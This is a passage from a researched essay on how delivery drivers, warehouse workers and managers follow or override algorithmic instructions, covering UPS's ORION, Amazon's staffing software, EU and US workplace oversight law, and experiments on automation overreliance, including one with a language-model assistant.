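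Deutsche Post uses a similar idea every day. *Human-Centric Parcel Delivery at Deutsche Post with Operations Research and Machine Learning* (Arıkan, Kranz and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that infers rules about the order of stops from past deliveries. For example, if couriers nearly always serve a school before the street behind it, the planner can keep that order and optimize the rest of the route. The company uses the method to plan routes in about 13,000 districts, and to provide live tracking and delivery windows for 1.6 million parcels a day.

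Arıkan and colleagues, who all work for the company, say that these custom routes were a main reason it could predict delivery windows accurately. A company can tell a customer when to expect a parcel only if it knows the order in which the courier will make his stops, so a slightly slower route that he follows may be more useful than a faster one that he rearranges.

Dieter, Caron and Schryen, in *Integrating driver behavior into last-mile delivery routing* (2023), propose a compromise between the two approaches. A neural network predicts the route a driver would take. An optimizer then looks for a cheaper route that departs from the predicted one by no more than a set amount. The company chooses that limit, and so decides how much weight to give to drivers' habits.

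They tested the method on 1,000 of the Amazon routes. Most of the savings came from small changes to the order of stops. On a scale where 0 means an identical order and 1 a completely different one, raising the limit on changes above about 0.15 brought little further improvement. The optimizer cut costs by up to 4% when late and early arrivals carried no penalty, and by about 28% when they carried a heavy one. These savings were calculated against the predicted driver routes, and nobody drove the new routes.

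Dieter and colleagues assume that habits shared by many drivers are more likely to reflect knowledge than preference, because preferences vary between drivers. The Shanghai results cast doubt on this, because couriers appear to share a preference for the nearest stop, and a model trained on their routes would learn it along with any real knowledge of the streets. This habit can explain much of what drivers did in Dieter and colleagues' own test, where a rule that picks the nearest customer, finishing each zone first, correctly identified the driver's next customer 75.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% for the neural network. Dieter and colleagues acknowledge that separating knowledge from preference would require information about why drivers chose their routes.

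### ORION at UPS

UPS, the American parcel company, has tried both ignoring its drivers' habits and building on them. Its route planner is called ORION (On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation). *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes these efforts from the company's side and was written by UPS employees who worked on such systems.

Before ORION, each driver roughly followed a base route, a fixed path engineers had drawn through all the streets of an area. Loaders arranged parcels in the van in the same order. Since not every street had a delivery every day, UPS taught drivers to use their judgment to adjust the path.

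The first version of ORION did not account for the base route. A team followed its routes by car for several months and concluded that drivers could not use them. The order of stops changed from day to day and did not match how the van was loaded, so drivers needed more time to find each parcel. Some business deliveries also came near the end of the day, when drivers were supposed to be collecting parcels from those customers. Errors in the map data made the routes worse. UPS stopped the tests and gave the team 12 months to show that the concept worked or shut the project down.

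The team then spent months building routes by hand to work out what made a route usable. In the revised version, each customer has a preferred range of positions in the day's order, based on the base route and past deliveries. ORION can move a customer outside that range, but it penalizes the route for doing so. The team also added penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets, both of which can cause accidents.

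In 2008, UPS tried the new version on all the routes of a centre in York, Pennsylvania, with about 20 drivers. Testing a whole centre prevented the team from mistaking work shifted between routes for a saving. Results improved only after the team corrected the company's data and maps and trained the drivers and managers. UPS repeated the test at two more centres in 2009, then at eight others, and expected to reach its 55,000 American drivers by the end of 2016.

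Holland and colleagues report that ORION cost $295 million and had saved $320 million by December 2015, with expected savings of $300 million to $400 million a year once all drivers used it. A UPS group that reported to the chief financial officer, and had no stake in the project, checked the estimates. But the deployment team could leave a centre only after performance had improved by a set amount for at least two weeks. This rule was a sensible guard against careless installation, but it also meant that the team kept working until the numbers were good. The savings also include the effects of better maps, updated work measurements and training, so they are stronger evidence for the programme as a whole than for obeying every ORION instruction.

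Holland and colleagues write that UPS's ORION software adjusts the base route better than drivers do on average, but that some drivers can do better than ORION. According to *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, a 2016 article in the trade publication Transport Topics, UPS encouraged drivers to use their own judgment if they saw a way to improve the order of stops. For example, a driver ahead of schedule might make an extra stop in the area. At that time, ORION did not update a route after the driver had left, so drivers who found a street closed had to work out a new order themselves.

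Teamsters for a Democratic Union, a reform movement within the union that represents UPS drivers, gave a less favourable account. Its *Meet ORION* (2014) agreed that drivers could "break trace", meaning depart from ORION's delivery order, but said that the company's target was for them to follow it 85% of the time, and that managers called in drivers who fell short.

TDU also said drivers had reported bad instructions from ORION, including to go the wrong way down a one-way street and to deliver to both sides of a divided road that they could not cross. On many routes, drivers have to unload bulky deliveries early to make room to move in the van, and TDU said ORION could not account for this. TDU expected UPS to fix some of the faults over time.

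The two accounts may partly describe different stages of ORION's introduction, because TDU was writing in January 2014, when only about 7,000 UPS drivers had it. An 85% target also leaves drivers some room for judgment. If it counts individual stops, a driver with 140 stops could take 21 out of order. But like any override rate, it treats useful and wasteful departures the same, so a driver with a badly planned route could need more departures than the target allows. Neither TDU nor UPS gives figures for how often drivers' departures saved time.

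### Why comparing followed and overridden routes misleads

A company that logs overrides could compare how long routes took on average when drivers followed them and when they overrode them. The result could easily be wrong, because drivers choose when to override. For example, if they override mostly on days with roadworks that are missing from the company's maps, the overridden routes could take longer on average even if overriding saved time.

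| | Routes followed | Time if followed | Routes overridden | Time if overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days | 45 | 7 h 00 min | 5 | 7 h 15 min |
| Days with roadworks | 10 | 9 h 00 min | 40 | 8 h 30 min |

Of the 45 route overrides, 40 saved half an hour each and the other five lost a quarter of an hour. Overridden routes still took longer on average than followed ones (8 hours 22 minutes, compared with 7 hours 22 minutes) because drivers mostly overrode the plan on difficult days.

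Overrides can also look better than they are if drivers make their own changes mainly when they are ahead of schedule, as in the UPS example. A company can reduce this problem by comparing routes with similar numbers of stops, since Li and Phillips and the Shanghai study both found more departures on routes with more stops. But it cannot adjust for a blocked street or a full car park that only the driver saw, and these are often the best reasons to override. Comparing the driver's time with the planned time doesn't solve this, because the plan assumed that the street was open.

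Random assignment would solve this problem. Alibaba's packing experiment used it to compare two algorithms. To test workers' discretion, a delivery company could draw lots each morning to decide which routes allow overrides. On the other routes, drivers would have to keep to the planned order unless it was unsafe, illegal or impossible. The company would compare all the routes in each group, including those where a driver was allowed to override the plan but did not. In the example above, routes with permission would average 7 hours 49 minutes and routes without it 8 hours, so the test would correctly show a saving of 11 minutes.

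This design measures the value of permitting overrides in general, but not which kinds are worth permitting. To test that, drivers could enter the stop they want to visit next and their reason, and the app could accept or decline each request at random. The safety exemption would still apply. The pricing experiment by Huelden and colleagues was similar, but it blocked only the least promising changes. A fair test of drivers' judgment would have to include their best ideas too.

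The company would need to measure the whole day, because going to the nearest stop first often looks efficient until the last hour. It should also count failed deliveries, late deliveries and injuries, since a route can be quick because the driver gave up on a customer or ran across a busy road. If drivers at a depot take over parcels from one another, the company should assign each depot as a whole to one group, so that help from one group does not change the other's results.

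Such a test needs many routes. If route times have a standard deviation of one hour, detecting an 11-minute difference with 80% probability takes about 480 routes in each group, and a 3-minute difference takes about 6,400. Small differences can still matter to a large company. Levis told Transport Topics that one minute per driver per day was worth $14.6 million a year to UPS.

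## Whether workers can use an override they formally have

A company can let its drivers reorder their stops and still see few useful changes, because drivers need more than permission. A **formal override** exists when the system accepts a choice other than the instructed one, for example through a skip button. A **usable override** also requires that the worker has time to use it, knows enough to judge when to use it, and will not suffer for using it. The packer with the lamp may have a menu listing every box size, but if changing the size takes 40 seconds and her manager looks only at how many parcels she packs an hour, she has a reason not to use the menu.

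Amazon told Bloomberg Businessweek in 2021 that most processes in its warehouses allow for human oversight or intervention. Even where workers formally have an override, whether they can use it depends on how the company measures work and on who decides which delays to excuse.

### What an override costs a worker who is timed

Cheon and Erickson studied this system from the workers' side. Starting in September 2020, Cheon followed three online communities run by Amazon warehouse workers, and she interviewed 16 workers by video during the two-year project. The interviewees were pickers, packers and stowers (who load goods onto shelves) at 16 sites in 12 US states, and none was a manager. Cheon did not observe work inside a warehouse, so the study relies on what workers said about it. People who discuss their jobs online may also be unusually unhappy with the tracking system, or unusually good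 at getting around it. The study can therefore show how the system pressures workers, but not how many of them feel that pressure.

Amazon's scanners log each item, and software converts the scans into units per hour, which workers call their rate. According to the online discussions, new pickers were expected to exceed 200 units an hour, and the figure rose to 420 in peak season. At 420, each pick takes less than nine seconds. A picker working at that pace who spends two minutes on a wrong instruction loses 14 picks. She can make them up within the hour by working about 3% faster for the other 58 minutes, but after four such stops she would have to work 15% faster. A picker who takes the time to deal with wrong instructions properly therefore has to work faster in an area with poor stock records than in one where the records are accurate.

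Losing even a few minutes could count against a worker. One worker told Cheon that managers treated 99.6% of the target rate as underperformance unless they accepted the worker's excuse. Over a ten-hour shift, the missing 0.4% is about 2.4 minutes.

The system also records "time off task" when too long passes between scans. Workers said the threshold was between two and five minutes, and that they might have to explain longer gaps. One said that more than two hours of time off task led to instant dismissal. Brown (2021), an Amazon worker, testified to the US Senate that pausing to wipe away sweat could lead to a written warning. The Senate HELP Committee's investigation of Amazon also found that the company disciplined workers for moving too slowly. Digital Trends described documents, obtained by The Verge, showing that Amazon fired hundreds of people at one warehouse between August 2017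 and September 2018 for missing efficiency thresholds.

These measures record the time an override takes but not the damage it prevents. If the packer stops to find a bigger box, the delay appears on her record immediately, but if she uses the small box and the lampshade breaks, the customer finds the damage later and her rate for the shift is unaffected. She may therefore have good reason to use the small box even when she knows it is the wrong one.

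Adherence scoring, such as the 85% target TDU reported at UPS, penalizes overriding more directly, because every deviation counts against the driver.

### Managers decide which delays to excuse

Managers can correct the record, so a slow hour does not automatically lead to a penalty. Workers told Cheon and Erickson that the system often logged them out or misrecorded what they were doing. One said that conveyor breakdowns, which she could not control, counted against her. When a gap appeared in the record, the worker had to explain it, and the manager could accept the explanation, give a warning or take the matter further.

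Managers' discretion to excuse lost time can make an override usable. A picker who stops to report a leaking bottle loses nothing if her manager clears the lost minutes, but she has to decide whether to stop before she knows if the manager will. One worker, whom the system had wrongly recorded as on break for an hour, said she was lucky to have a decent relationship with management and that the same error could cause trouble for other people. A new or unpopular worker may therefore be less able to use the same override.

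Workers also need to know what the system measures. Some of the workers Cheon interviewed did not learn about the tracking on their first day and pieced together how it worked from managers, colleagues or the online communities. Some tasks were not tracked automatically, so a worker who trained others had to enter a code by hand to explain why her scans had stopped. Someone who does not know such a code exists may avoid a useful interruption that would not have counted against her.

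### Tricks in place of overrides

Some workers dealt with unwelcome instructions by deceiving the system. One interviewee described a trick in which a picker whose assigned items were too spread out would log out of the scanner for five minutes. The software would give the slow route to someone else, and the first picker would log back in and usually get a better one. The picker had in effect refused a task, but the system recorded only an absence, and nobody learned whether anything was wrong with the route.

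Another worker printed the barcodes for items and their locations and scanned them in one place, which saved walking to each shelf. A stower with ten identical books would scan one book and the shelf ten times, then shelve the whole pile at once. He said this worked as long as he counted correctly. If he miscounted, the stock record would be wrong.

Cheon and Erickson compare such tricks to "work games" and do not treat them all as opposition to management. The term comes from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory and became absorbed in beating its production quotas. Workers gain some control and satisfaction from the game, and the company gets more output. Most of the Amazon tricks were meant to keep rates up, so Cheon and Erickson thought the company was unlikely to stop them. This suggests that a company can tolerate a lot of deviation as long as its main performance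 measure looks good, while a worker gets into trouble for an honest override that lowers it.

The same pressure can affect safety. A worker at a Nevada warehouse told Bloomberg Businessweek that colleagues had piled so many items on shelves that the shelves were in danger of collapsing. In 2021, regulators in Washington state fined Amazon over a warehouse in DuPont, where they found a direct connection between the pace of work and injuries. Amazon appealed and said it was changing its productivity tools to identify the problems employees faced.

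### AutoFlow and the managers at BFI4

Managers can also be discouraged from using an override they have. BFI4, an Amazon warehouse outside Seattle, uses a program, AutoFlow, to decide how many people should work at each station. Amazon began developing it in about 2014. The company brought in warehouse staff who had planned this work on spreadsheets, and engineers in Seattle turned their methods into software. Early versions recommended putting half an employee at one station and half at another.

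In spring 2019, according to Bloomberg Businessweek, executives told BFI4's managers to rely on AutoFlow's recommendations, which it updated every 15 minutes. The managers could override the system if they saw something go wrong, but their superiors mostly told them to hold back. Evan Shobe, who then ran the shipping department, said the early message was to "let the train run into the wall" and let the software's developers learn from it. He believed his team would have done better than the software. AutoFlow at first overreacted to modest changes in demand, sending workers to new stations and then back a couple of hours later.

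The reason for holding back was sensible. If a manager quietly corrects each bad assignment, engineers may never see the fault or learn how much delay it would have caused. But engineers could get some of that information with less disruption by asking managers to record what they would have changed and why. While the errors continued, the workers had to do the extra walking and Shobe's department had to absorb the delays, though neither group had chosen to.

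The software improved over time, and Amazon later moved troubleshooting from individual warehouses to an office in Arizona, where each employee could monitor several sites. The magazine's account does not compare BFI4 with a warehouse where managers kept overriding the software, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from not overriding its errors.

### Amazon's newer staffing tools

In July 2026, Business Insider reported on a similar conflict over newer software, based on internal Amazon documents and Slack messages. HuffPost's Spanish-language account of that report, *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, names three programs. Doplers calculates how many staff a warehouse needs, Full Facility Load Balancing recommends moving workers between areas, and Right Link Station automatically records the activity of support staff.

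Managers, not the workers being moved, were the ones overriding these tools. Some ignored the recommendations or asked engineers to turn off the automated controls. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a detailed account in Chinese, describes one manager who asked for the controls to be switched off immediately and promised to explain later. Minutes later, a product manager agreed to suspend enforcement. According to the documents, some sites had also "hidden" working hours by editing time records. Unlike switching off enforcement with permission, which is an override, hiding hours is a workaround that leaves Amazon with false data about how many people a job needs. One of the workers Cheon interviewed had also described managers hiding hours, in that case to keep poor productivity figures off their own records.

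Managers complained that the software recommended cutting staff after brief dips in volume, much as AutoFlow had overreacted in 2019, and that it took people away from urgent work. One asked whether it understood that a tall, heavy man was much better at chasing packages than a 67-year-old woman who weighed under 100 pounds. In these cases, the managers plausibly had information that the software lacked. But some managers also wanted to keep more people in their own areas to protect output there, which could leave another area short of workers.

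Time was another obstacle to careful review. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), Full Facility Load Balancing rechecks staffing about every three minutes, or about 200 times in a ten-hour shift. A program that updates every 15 minutes would do so 40 times. A manager could think about each of 40 recommendations, but would probably have to accept or ignore most of 200 without much thought.

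Amazon's documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. That is roughly $28 per hour saved, which suggests that most of the money would come from paying for fewer hours. A manager who keeps two extra people at a station reduces that saving. Amazon disputed the projections, saying they came from hypothetical models.

The company concluded in its planning documents that recommendations alone were not enough. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes one document: "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026." The plans included limits on how far managers could depart from the software, and IT之家 reports that one measure of success was a fall in manual changes to staffing. Manual changes could fall because the recommendations had improved or because managers could no longer reject them.

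According to another document, Amazon could not meaningfully measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions. This is partly right because, as at BFI4, nobody sees what an overridden recommendation would have done. But if Amazon enforces every recommendation, nobody sees what the manager's choice would have done. As with delivery routes, Amazon could measure the results of both by randomly assigning which decisions follow the algorithm and which follow the manager.

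Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of its report was wrong. It said it was testing the tools at a small number of US sites, managers still made the final staffing decisions, and the software only gave them better information. It also said that the documents came from an early stage of planning and did not reflect how the system currently worked, and that the Slack channel contained comments from only a handful of managers. Amazon's reply is consistent with managers having overridden the tools during a trial, and a plan for hard enforcement does not prove that Amazon has introduced it. Even if managers have the final say, a worker sent to an unsuitable station by the software still depends on her manager to object.

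### Green's objection to human oversight

Keeping a person in charge of the final decision may not solve the problem either. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, and others required a person to review the result or make the final decision. All concerned oversight at the moment of decision, such as a judge choosing whether to follow a risk score that recommends releasing a defendant.

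Most of the research Green reviews suggests that people cannot reliably do what these oversight policies ask of them. If they can't, he argues, requiring oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable without correcting its faults. An agency can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard when it adopts the system, and then blame that person when the system causes harm.

He recommends requiring an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

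One reply is that oversight fails when the overseer lacks authority or information, and that an organisation can supply both. The automotive parts retailer in Kesavan's field experiment, for example, made more profit when people could adjust the forecasts its software used. Software that directs physical work may also be easier to oversee than software that scores risk. A packer can see whether a lamp fits in a box, while a judge who detains a defendant never finds out what the defendant would have done if released.

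This reply answers the objection that people cannot oversee algorithms at all, but it supports Green's demand for evidence. A company that relies on a packer to catch wrong box sizes should be able to show that she has time to catch them and does catch them. Green's warning about blame also applies to warehouses, where an employer could add a skip button, keep a quota that discourages its use, and then blame the packer for every broken lamp. Green notes that much of his analysis applies outside government, although his examples come from courts, welfare agencies and similar offices.

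### European rules for people who oversee software

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is meant to give overseers the authority and information they need. Its main duties apply to high-risk AI systems. Under Annex III, these include systems intended to make decisions about promotion, dismissal or the terms of work, to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour.

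An AI system that scores pickers on their speed appears to fall within the Act's list. A program that calculates box sizes from product dimensions probably does not, because it neither evaluates packers nor assigns tasks based on their behavior. Route-planning software seems to fall outside the list if it assigns stops by location alone, but probably falls within it if it gives the hardest routes to the fastest drivers. The Act may therefore cover software that leaves workers worse off for overriding an instruction, but not the software that gives the instruction.

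Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

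These provisions mainly strengthen the position of the person who reviews the software's output. A picker has a right to know about the system, but Article 14 does not give her an override unless her employer makes her an overseer. These duties do not apply yet, because the EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amending law took effect in July.

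The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) goes further for people who work through digital labour platforms, such as ride-hailing drivers and food couriers. It does not normally cover warehouse staff employed by a retailer. Article 10 requires platforms to have enough people to oversee their automated systems, and to evaluate how those systems affect workers at least every two years. The overseers must have the authority to override automated decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing their job. A manager who switches off a staffing tool would benefit from similar protection, but the AI Act's oversight articles do not provide it.

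Only a human may decide to suspend or close a driver's or courier's account. Under Article 11, workers can also ask for an explanation of decisions made or supported by automated systems and request a review of the more serious ones, such as a refusal to pay. The platform must answer a request for review within two weeks. That could help a driver who has lost her account, but it is too slow for one deciding whether to skip a closed street. Article 12 addresses the pressure behind an instruction more directly by forbidding platforms to use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health.

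Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Until a country does so, a driver there generally cannot enforce these rights directly against a private platform.

### The right to leave danger

Older safety laws protect workers whether a person or software gave the instruction. Under Article 8 of EU Directive 89/391, workers who leave their workstation because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger must not suffer any disadvantage for it. If the danger is serious and imminent and they cannot reach their supervisor, they may also take appropriate steps themselves, using the knowledge and equipment they have. They are protected for this too, unless they act carelessly or negligently.

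If the software directs a picker under a collapsing rack, she can therefore refuse to go, even if it has no skip button. The protection does not cover instructions that are merely wasteful, and strain that builds up slowly from an excessive quota may not count as imminent danger.

The equivalent US federal regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12, has more conditions. An employer may not punish a worker who refuses in good faith to face a dangerous condition and has no reasonable alternative. A reasonable person would have to conclude that there is a real danger of death or serious injury and too little time for the normal enforcement process to remove it. Where possible, the worker must first have asked the employer to correct the problem.

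The US Supreme Court upheld this regulation in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), a case about two maintenance workers who refused to walk on a wire-mesh screen high above a factory floor. The Court noted that the rule does not require employers to pay workers for tasks they refuse to do. A warehouse worker who refuses a dangerous task can therefore be legally protected from discipline but still lose wages.

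### California's limits on warehouse quotas

California's warehouse quota law (Labor Code sections 2100 to 2112) directly addresses the consequences workers face for stopping work. The legislature passed it in September 2021, and it has applied since January 2022. It covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse, or 1,000 across warehouses in the state.

These employers must give workers a written description of each quota and the penalties for missing it. They may not enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking meal or rest breaks, using the toilet or complying with health and safety laws. Time spent complying with those laws counts as productive time. For example, if they require workers to clear an overloaded shelf, a California employer could not treat those minutes as time off task.

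The law also gives workers some of the information that Cheon's interviewees lacked. A worker who believes a quota has caused a violation of her rights can request her speed records for the previous 90 days. If the employer punishes her within 90 days of her first such request in a year, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

Of these laws, California's does the most to help the person receiving the instructions use an override, but only when safety or a legally required break is at stake. A packer who spends two minutes finding a box that will protect the lamp has no similar right to have that time counted as productive. The law also covers only employees who work at the warehouse, so it does little for the driver who delivers the parcel.

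## Why people follow wrong instructions

A packer may have time to change a box, and a manager who would excuse the delay, but still use the wrong box because she doesn't notice the mistake. Researchers distinguish two such errors. A **commission error** is acting on a wrong instruction when other available information would have shown it was wrong. For example, the packer puts the lamp in a tight box as instructed, even though its fragile shade is in plain view. An **omission error** is missing a problem because the software did not flag it, such as when she packs a leaking bottle because her screen shows no warning.

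Omission errors are harder to count than commission errors. When a lamp marks the wrong box, the company can compare that box with the one it needed, but when the software misses a leak, there is no instruction to check. Neither term covers a picker who takes a sealed carton with the wrong goods inside, because she could not have seen that anything was wrong.

### Why checking declines

Software that is usually right gives people little reason to keep checking it. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes a feedback loop in which each correct recommendation adds to a person's trust, so they put less effort into checking the next one. If nothing goes wrong, they check even less. Human factors researchers call this **complacency**, though a picker who has walked to 500 correct locations may now be using that attention to watch for forklifts rather than being lazy.

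Checking also takes time. Suppose checking a location takes five seconds and one instruction in 500 is wrong. A picker who checks every instruction spends about 42 minutes for each error she catches. If a wrong pick takes 15 minutes to fix, checking takes more time than it saves. If one instruction in 50 is wrong, she spends only about four minutes per error, and checking is worthwhile. It can also be worthwhile when errors are rare but dangerous, such as an instruction to put a pallet on a rack that can't hold it. But a picker on a quota may skip even a worthwhile check, because checking lowers her own pick rate.

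More accurate software can lead to more uncaught errors if workers check it less carefully. In a hypothetical example, software gives 5 wrong instructions in every 100 and workers catch 80% of them, so one gets through. After an update, it gives only 2 wrong instructions in every 100, but workers have relaxed and catch only 30% of them, so an average of 1.4 get through.

### An aid that was wrong once

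Reichenbach and colleagues tested how 88 engineering students checked an automated aid while supervising a simulated life support system for a spacecraft. When a part failed, an alarm came on and the aid offered a diagnosis. If the student accepted it, the aid ordered the repair. To check the diagnosis first, the student had to click on tank levels, flow meters and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. The students also had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

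The students had practised for about four hours, learned to diagnose seven faults without the diagnostic aid and passed a test. The researchers had warned them that the aid was not perfectly reliable and that they should always check it. Even so, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail accepted its first wrong diagnosis. The other 44 had seen it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and only 2 of them accepted another at the end.

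| Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

The effect of an earlier failure was statistically significant, but it would not have been by the same test if one more student who had seen a failure had accepted the wrong diagnosis.

The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. The feedback loop predicts more errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, but students who had seen no failure made fewer errors after 20. A session of about two hours may be too short to produce the habits of a picker who has used the same handheld for two years.

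In the longer sessions, students who had seen a failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to check a correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. They kept checking this thoroughly until the end, even as their trust in the aid recovered, and did not take significantly longer to decide. Reichenbach and colleagues say this confirms an earlier experiment by Bahner, Hueper and Manzey, in which people who had encountered failures during training were less complacent afterwards. Every student had received the warning, so a warning alone seems to have had less effect than seeing the aid get something wrong.

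Because an alarm announced every fault, the experiment tested commission errors but not omission errors.

### Looking without taking it in

Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not looked at all the readings they needed. The other five had looked at all of them and accepted the diagnosis anyway. When the researchers questioned them immediately afterwards, four of the five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, although it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it.

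Reichenbach and colleagues call those four students' mistake "looking-but-not-seeing". By contrast, only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had trouble recalling the readings. Faulty memory may explain part of the difference, because someone who has just accepted a diagnosis may remember the evidence as matching it. In earlier studies with the same kind of task, 20% to 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, and up to half of those had looked at all the information they needed.

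A record of someone's checks can look perfect even if the person learned nothing from them. A picker may scan the shelf, read out the code and glance at the label, as the software requires, and still put the wrong shirt in the tote.

### The robot in the smoke

People may also follow a wrong instruction because they assume the system, or whoever installed it, is responsible for getting it right. This assumption is harder to demonstrate than a skipped check because it depends on what people believe about their own role. Researchers at Georgia Tech suggested a related explanation after an experiment with a staged fire.

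In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. Half the participants saw it navigate badly. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, it sometimes went into the wrong room and circled twice before entering the right one.

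While the participants were in the meeting room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that when the participants opened the door, the robot's sign was lit and the robot was directing them to an exit at the back of the building instead of a nearby doorway marked with exit signs. All 26 followed the robot.

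However, only 13 of them had seen the robot perform badly. Even if one person in five would normally refuse to follow it after seeing that, a group of 13 would have about a 5% chance of including nobody who refused. Following the robot was also not clearly a mistake, because it was pointing to a real exit.

Some smaller follow-up tests are stronger evidence of overreliance. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World that, of all 42 participants in the research, 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit.

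The researchers considered several reasons why the earlier failure had so little effect. The robot may have become an "authority figure" under the time pressure of an emergency, the Georgia Tech Research Institute reported. The participants may also have known that they were in no real danger, or followed out of politeness. Many were students, who may be more trusting of technology, and some may have thought that following was part of the experiment. Similarly, a new picker might follow a strange instruction because she assumes the company wants it done that way.

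Robinette and colleagues also wrote that people seemed willing to believe in the robot's stated purpose even after it had made mistakes in a related task. Seeing the robot get lost on the way to a meeting room may have given participants little evidence about whether it could find the emergency exits. In Lee and See's terms, trust can be specific to one function. The only thing the researchers found that stopped people from following the robot was a mistake during the emergency itself, and some followed it even then.

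People seem to follow evacuation robots readily. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) reports an experiment with 112 people in which a smoke alarm went off without warning. About 95% of participants followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit.

Simulations may give different results. The Georgia Tech Research Institute reports that in earlier simulation-based research without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* that people in a simulated evacuation were more likely to follow a robot against the movement of a crowd if it explained its directions. An explanation can therefore increase reliance without improving the directions.

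### Wrong steps from a language-model assistant

Assembly guidance may give dozens of directions in a row, compared with one or two from an evacuation robot. *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026), a University of Vienna master's thesis, reports two laboratory studies of this kind of guidance, both carried out in Graz, Austria. Participants wore augmented reality headsets and operated a juice-mixing rig that imitated an industrial machine, with vessels, pumps and sensors. They could read a manual on a virtual display, and some could also ask for instructions from an assistant based on a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots.

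The first study, in August and September 2025, compared 18 people who had the assistant with 18 who had only the manual. The assistant was highly accurate, so Rejc measured trust, workload and gaze but not overreliance. In the first task, people with the assistant looked at its chat window for an average of 3 minutes 44 seconds and at the manual for 2 minutes 31 seconds. Those who trusted it more also reported a lower workload. They may have found the task easier because they relied more on the assistant and did less of the thinking themselves, or they may have trusted the assistant more because the task felt easy.

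For the second study, in December 2025 and January 2026, Rejc recruited 18 people who had never used the rig. In the first of three tasks, the assistant gave wrong instructions for 3 of the 16 steps. The errors were plausible, but the relevant manual page, which was correct, appeared beside the chat window. Eleven people followed at least one wrong instruction, and four followed all three. Participants followed 21 of the 54 wrong instructions, or 39%.

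The 11 people who followed at least one wrong instruction completed 69% of the steps correctly, compared with 94% for those who followed none. The 11 followed just under two wrong instructions each on average, or about 12% of the 16 steps, which explains only about half of the gap. They may have been less careful throughout, or one wrong step may have led to another.

Participants who trusted AI more after the first task had also followed more wrong instructions. Rejc takes this as a sign that people with more trust are more likely to be misled, but she also suggests that spotting the errors lowered trust. The second explanation fits the timing better, because most of the difference in trust appeared after the task. Before the task, average trust on a five-point scale was 3.14 among those who went on to follow a wrong instruction and 2.98 among those who did not. Afterwards, it was 2.92 and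 2.17.

Eye tracking showed that people who trusted AI more spent less time looking at the manual across the three tasks. But in the first task, viewing time did not predict who would follow the wrong instructions. Those who followed them looked at the manual for an average of 5 minutes 33 seconds, compared with 4 minutes 49 seconds for the rest. This is consistent with looking-but-not-seeing, although total viewing time cannot show whether someone read the right line before acting. Both groups reported similar workloads, so there is little sign that those who followed the wrong instructions were more overloaded.

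Neither the engineering students nor Rejc's volunteers had much experience of the work. A technician who has fitted the same pump a hundred times may recognise a wrong step at once, or may have stopped reading closely because the last hundred instructions were right. These experiments cannot show which is more common. Two experiments that recruited workers measured how well they learned a task and whether they noticed a hazard, not whether they followed wrong instructions.

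### What guided workers do not learn

A worker has to know the right step to catch a wrong one, and detailed guidance can keep people from learning it. *Augmented Reality Can Impede Optimization of Production* (Sprovieri, 2022) describes a study of this at a German manufacturer by researchers from the Technical University of Munich, the University of Wisconsin-Madison and a hospital in Mainz. They taught 50 workers two new tasks in the production of electronic devices. Half of the workers used paper instructions and half used augmented reality glasses.

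Workers with the glasses needed almost 44% less time to master the difficult task and nearly 15% less for the simple one. When the researchers then took the instructions away, the workers who had learned with the glasses were 23% slower on the difficult task than those who had learned from paper.

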